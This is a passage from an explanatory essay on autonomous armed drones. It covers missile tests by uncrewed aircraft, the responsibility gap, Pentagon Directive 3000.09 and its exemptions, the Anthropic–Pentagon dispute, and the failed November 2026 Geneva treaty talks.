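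Turkey and Australia fired live missiles first. In November 2025 a Turkish Kızılelma tracked a jet-powered target drone with its own radar and destroyed it with a beyond-visual-range missile. In December an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat also destroyed a target drone with such a missile, with help from two crewed aircraft. An operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft took charge of the MQ-28, and an F/A-18F fighter found the target and shared its position. The MQ-28 moved into firing position and fired after the E-7A operator authorised the attack.

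An uncrewed aircraft can therefore shoot at long range, which the Predator over Iraq couldn't do in 2002. But a target drone doesn't jam or shoot back, so shooting at one doesn't show how the aircraft would fare against a fighter that does both.

In the Australian test, a person in another aircraft gave permission to fire. The US Air Force has also said that a human operator will direct any use of lethal force. If that operator is in a nearby fighter, the order can go over a short direct link, without the satellite delay. But that pilot may be dodging a missile while supervising several drones. With five seconds to approve a shot, the pilot can do little more than trust the software's identification, and the experiments with a random robot adviser suggest that people easily do that.

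Who is in danger matters as much here as it does with a Reaper. An uncrewed fighter protects a pilot's life when it shoots at an aircraft attacking the crewed fighter. If the enemy attacks only the drone, the pilot can let it be destroyed, and air forces want these aircraft partly because they can accept losing them.

### Could a drone shoot back automatically?

Guns such as Phalanx already fire at incoming missiles without a human order, and giving a drone similar authority would be technically possible. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the drone shoots at.

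Letting the aircraft use decoys and jamming on its own is easy to justify, because it could react almost at once and hurt nobody. In the ten-second example of a missile fired at a Reaper, the crew's command reached the aircraft five seconds after launch. Shooting down the incoming missile would also be fairly easy to justify, if someone built a light enough interceptor.

Firing a Hellfire at the launcher, by contrast, would kill its crew without saving the aircraft, because the Hellfire's flight in that example takes longer than the enemy missile's, and automation doesn't shorten it. The best reason for automatic return fire would be to protect other people, such as a patrol that the same attackers are about to shoot at again.

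Firing at people requires much harder judgements than firing at a missile. A missile flying at a ship at twice the speed of sound is hard to mistake for anything else, and destroying it wrongs nobody. The people who launched it may have left, be trying to surrender, or have a family sheltering next door. Someone has to decide whether they are lawful targets and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. An enemy who knew the drone's rule for firing back could also exploit it by firing one shot from a school roof and leaving.

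Mistakes are likely even with good sensors. Suppose software watches a town for muzzle flashes and registers 1,000 flashes of light in a day, ten of them shots at a patrol. It recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 990, which come from things like welding, headlights and fireworks. It would return fire about 19 times, and about ten of those attacks would be on people who hadn't shot at anyone. (The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real attacks are rare.)

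Missile defences also make fatal mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a returning RAF Tornado for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A system that fires at launch sites would face that kind of error far more often, because the ground is full of people and vehicles, whereas the sky around a ship is mostly empty.

A useful compromise is to automate a drone's defences but leave the decision to shoot back to its crew. Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks, automatically destroys incoming rockets and works out where they came from, but the tank's crew decides whether to fire at that place. A drone could similarly release decoys and turn its camera to the launch point, then let the crew decide what to do. That would save most of the time crews now spend searching for the launch point.

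The strongest case for letting an aircraft choose its own targets is in open war, against air defences. The Harpy already dives on radars without further orders, and a military radar is far easier to recognise than a hostile person. A commander might reasonably allow that for an hour over an area known to be empty of civilians. Over a town or in peacetime, the commander would be leaving a decision that could kill bystanders or start a war to software.

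### Sparrow's responsibility gap

If such a drone kills the wrong people, someone should answer for it. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon nobody fairly could. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A truly autonomous weapon makes choices that its designers and commanders can't fully predict or control.
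3. It is unfair to blame the designers for a choice they didn't intend and couldn't foresee, as long as they warned users of the weapon's limits.
4. It is unfair to blame the commander for the same choice, since the commander didn't control it either.
5. The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
6. So nobody is responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

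The first premise is stricter than it looks, because people die in war through honest mistakes. After the Kabul strike of 2021, for example, the Pentagon found nobody to punish. Sparrow can answer that an investigator could still examine why the people involved in that strike acted and how careful they were, even if they turned out to be blameless. With an autonomous weapon, no person made the choice that an investigator would need to examine.

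The second premise only partly fits today's drones. Kramer notes that a system which learns from data can behave in ways no one fully predicts. But a Ukrainian drone expert described the Zaporizhzhia drone as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Perhaps nobody predicted the wall, but somebody trained the drone to attack propane tanks and somebody sent it to a petrol station where people were likely to be, so there is no responsibility gap for that attack.

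The usual reply to Sparrow disputes the fourth premise. Small Wars Journal gives the legal version, that commanders remain responsible for the systems they employ. The reply also makes moral sense. Suppose a commander launches 100 drones, knowing that each has a 2 per cent chance of attacking the wrong object. The commander can't predict which drones will do so but should expect about two to, and has decided that the mission is worth that risk. The commander can be blamed for that decision without controlling each drone. Designers can be responsible in a similar way if they hid the error rate or tested carelessly.

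The reply is weaker when the commander had good reason to trust an error rate that turned out to be wrong. Perhaps tests showed 2 per cent, but the real rate rose to 20 after the enemy changed its camouflage or a software update changed the drone's behaviour. Convicting the commander of a crime would be unfair, and command responsibility doesn't help, since a drone isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime. Programmers, testers and the officials who approved the update might each deserve only a little blame. The state could still owe compensation, but Sparrow was asking for a person who could fairly be held responsible.

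Even when someone is to blame, proving it may be impossible. Small Wars Journal warns that drones working without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. A Reaper's video and chat logs survive the strike, but an autonomous drone may destroy its only record when it explodes. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia got some of their evidence from drones that had failed to explode and whose computers weren't encrypted. Ukrainian companies already encrypt their drones' computers so that Russia can't copy the software, but encryption would also make it harder for an outside investigator to find out why a drone had attacked.

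## What rules require a human to decide?

No treaty requires a person to approve each attack by an armed drone, and neither American nor British policy does. The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, but it doesn't specify how close to the attack the last human decision must come. Governments and campaigners have proposed several phrases to fill that gap, which differ in meaning more than they seem to. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva couldn't agree even to negotiate binding rules.

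### Three phrases

"Meaningful human control" is the most demanding of the phrases. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought it into the debate in 2013, and many governments that want a treaty now use it. It has no agreed definition, but on a strict reading, the person using the weapon must understand how it will behave, know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the specific attack, and be able to stop the attack in time. The strict reading also requires someone to be answerable for the result.

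Under Pentagon policy, the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, but the policy doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats have argued that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that it need not involve controlling the weapon by hand. A commander may therefore exercise this judgment before launch, by deciding where to send a weapon and what it may attack.

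"Context-appropriate human involvement" is British. It can mean watching the weapon live or setting its limits beforehand.

Suppose a commander sends a one-way attack drone to destroy any tank of one model in an empty stretch of steppe, 10 km by 10 km. Scouts searched the area an hour earlier and saw no civilians. The drone has no radio link and disarms itself after 40 minutes. It finds and hits one such tank. The commander chose the kind of target, the place and the time, which could satisfy both the American and British phrases. The attack fails the strict reading of meaningful human control, because nobody knew which tank the drone would hit, and nobody could have stopped it if a farmer's car had pulled up alongside.

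| Attack | Meaningful human control, read strictly | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Context-appropriate human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot locks on to a truck, the link fails, and software finishes the dive | Probably met, if the dive is short | Met | Met |
| The drone hunts tanks on the empty steppe with no link | Not met | Can be met | Arguably met |
| A drone over a town picks out gunmen and fires unless its operator objects within two seconds | Not met | Doubtful | Doubtful |

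In the last case a person is watching live and can veto the attack, unlike the commander of the steppe drone. But two seconds is too short to judge whether a figure in a street is a gunman, and people who are unsure tend to go along with software. A rule that only required someone to have a veto over each attack would allow the attack in the town and forbid the one on the steppe, although the town attack is much more likely to kill a civilian.

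### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, describes it as the first major update. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the original neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop" (someone who must approve each attack). The 2023 text doesn't do either.

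The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank.

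The steppe drone is therefore autonomous. A drone that finishes its dive on a truck the pilot has locked on to is semi-autonomous, even after the link fails, because the pilot selected the truck. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia used software to choose its final target. If they are right, it would count as autonomous. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, including laser-guided ones such as the Hellfire that the Reaper usually carries.

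Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first review and the head of acquisition for the second. They must check, among other things, that:

- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force;
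- the weapon keeps to the intended time and area, and otherwise breaks off or gets further input from its operator;
- the design takes account of risks to people and things that aren't targets;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

Before the weapon is fielded, they must also see results from tests under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the setting requires a new review.

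This process is demanding on paper, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The Pentagon was still releasing little information in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

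### The exemption for defending drones

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, including certain weapons that defend drones. The exemption for drone defense covers systems that select and attack "materiel" (equipment) to protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels deployed on operations. An operator must supervise the system and be able to stop an attack. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) limited a similar exemption to bases and vehicles with people in them.

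The 2023 exemption for defending people is narrower in one respect than the one for defending drones. A supervised system that protects a crewed ship can skip the review only if it provides local defence and intercepts attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption for drones has no such limit. Read literally, the directive gives a supervised weapon more freedom to protect an uncrewed aircraft than a crewed ship. The directive's flow chart contains the same difference, so it is probably not a drafting error.

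Suppose engineers gave a Reaper automatic defences, with its crew supervising.

| What the Reaper does by itself | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|
| Jams the radar that is tracking it | No, because jamming is non-lethal and the radar is equipment |
| Shoots down the incoming missile | No, because the missile is equipment |
| Fires at the missile launcher, with soldiers inside | Unclear |
| Fires at a machine gunner | Yes, because the target is a person |
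| Fires at the launcher when nobody is able to stop it | Yes, because nobody is supervising |

The directive doesn't specify whether a vehicle with soldiers inside is a materiel target. Armies usually count a vehicle as equipment even when people are inside, so the exemption may well apply. If it does, the Pentagon could field a system that kills a launcher's crew to protect an uncrewed aircraft, without any of the three senior officials having reviewed the system.

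The system would still need testing, a legal review and ordinary approval before anyone could use it, and its operators would still have to follow the rules of engagement. Klein and the 2005 text seem to disagree about whether those rules let a crew kill to protect a drone, and the directive doesn't settle the question.

A crew in Nevada would also have little time to supervise an automatic shot. If the Reaper in the earlier ten-second example had fired a Hellfire automatically, the crew would have had only the last five seconds to steer the missile away from the launcher before losing the aircraft and its laser.

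A jammed link would end supervision. The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft from selecting new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version dropped that provision, although a drone designed to select new targets without contact would now count as autonomous and need the full review.

### Rewriting the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders the military to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that month about the dangers of a hasty revision. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*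 for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

No new version of the directive seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. No waiver is publicly known, but that is weak evidence that none has been granted, because the directive doesn't require the Pentagon to announce one.

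Congress may put some of the directive into law. In 2026, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that would require human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve. The bill would also write some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. A law would be harder to undo than the directive, which one deputy secretary signed and a successor can replace.

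Better-worded rules help little if people don't follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on Pentagon AI projects that included target-recognition weapons. Officials acknowledged that such projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

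A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tested whether a supplier can impose a stricter rule than the Pentagon's. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The company argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal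 appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### British and Chinese policy

In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Its 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is more flexible. The ministry opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life, from design to use. But it decides case by case what involvement is enough, and it doesn't require a person to watch every attack. The policy can therefore accommodate a ship's guns that react to a missile faster than any sailor could,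 and perhaps the drone on the steppe as well.

Article 36 of a 1977 treaty also legally requires Britain to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States never joined the treaty, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews as a matter of policy. Neither country usually publishes its reviews, so British policy is about as hard to check from outside as American policy.

In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five characteristics: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention or control at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

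On the natural reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, and hardly any weapon an army would want has them all. The steppe drone attacks only one model of tank and learns nothing on the way, so China's ban would not cover it. China can therefore support a ban without giving up much. The Pentagon's policy is stricter in practice, because it would at least send the steppe drone to three senior officials for review.

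### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulates the rest. In 2021, it proposed banning autonomous weapons with effects that users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban any autonomous weapon designed or used to attack people.

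Other autonomous weapons would have to meet four kinds of limit:

- on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks;
- on how long, how widely and how often the weapon may attack;
- on where people use it, for example only where there are no civilians;
- on supervision, so that a person can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

The steppe drone meets the first three but fails the last, because it has no link. With a working link, it might pass. A drone that automatically shoots down a missile would probably pass too. One that automatically fires back at a machine gunner would be illegal everywhere, whether it was protecting itself or a patrol. The ICRC's proposal therefore separates targets from threats more sharply than the Pentagon's exemption does, though it too would need a rule for a launcher with a crew inside.

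The ban on targeting people is the more contested part. Soldiers are lawful targets, and a human FPV pilot may already chase one into a building. But software is poor at recognising a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, whereas a tank can't surrender by itself and has no civilian use.

One objection to a treaty, made by both Russia and the United States, is that the existing law of armed conflict is enough because it already forbids attacking civilians with any weapon. It does forbid this, and it requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check the target. But it leaves open whether a check an hour before the attack is enough, or whether feasible precautions include fitting a radio link. A treaty could settle these details.

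American officials have also long argued that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths, because autonomy could make attacks more accurate. They may be right about some weapons, but this is a better argument against banning all autonomous weapons than against the ICRC's limits on time, place and target, which would still allow accurate weapons.

Cheating is a harder problem. The difference between a drone that follows a pilot's chosen truck and one that chooses its own may be a few lines of code, which an inspector can't see from outside and can't read if the software is encrypted. An army that obeyed a treaty might lose drones to jamming while a cheating enemy's drones kept finding targets. Supporters can answer that states still value the law against killing prisoners, which is also hard to verify. But breaking a drone treaty might help an army win battles, which killing prisoners rarely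 does.

### Geneva, November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. In 1995 its members banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and campaigners regard that ban as a model. But members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 states can block a decision (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

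A group of government experts working on elements of a possible agreement met twice more in 2026, in March and around the start of September. It adopted a report at the second meeting, but only after the United States and Russia had weakened the text, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in a newsletter on disarmament talks.

Support for going further was broad. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to five, with eight abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling on the experts to finish their work with a view to negotiations. The full Assembly adopted it the next month by a similarly large majority. Russia voted against it, as did the United States, which had voted for a resolution on the subject a year earlier.

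The convention's review conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to finish within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

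Løvold describes how the proposal weakened. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became a protocol again, then an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still called on states to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and its delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 the draft contained none of these words. The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. with a decision "to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may turn out to have no legal force.

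Bot Mutiny attributes the collapse to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States. Both accounts can be right, because Russia refused the final compromises after the two countries had spent months weakening the text together. The result gives each of them a veto over whatever comes next.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can pursue one outside the Geneva talks. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and within days the General Assembly adopted it by a vote. Other governments negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs outside the UN. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in one of these ways could be much stricter than anything Russia would accept in Geneva, but it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United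 States almost certainly wouldn't. Members might also leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine ban since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they wanted mines to defend their borders.
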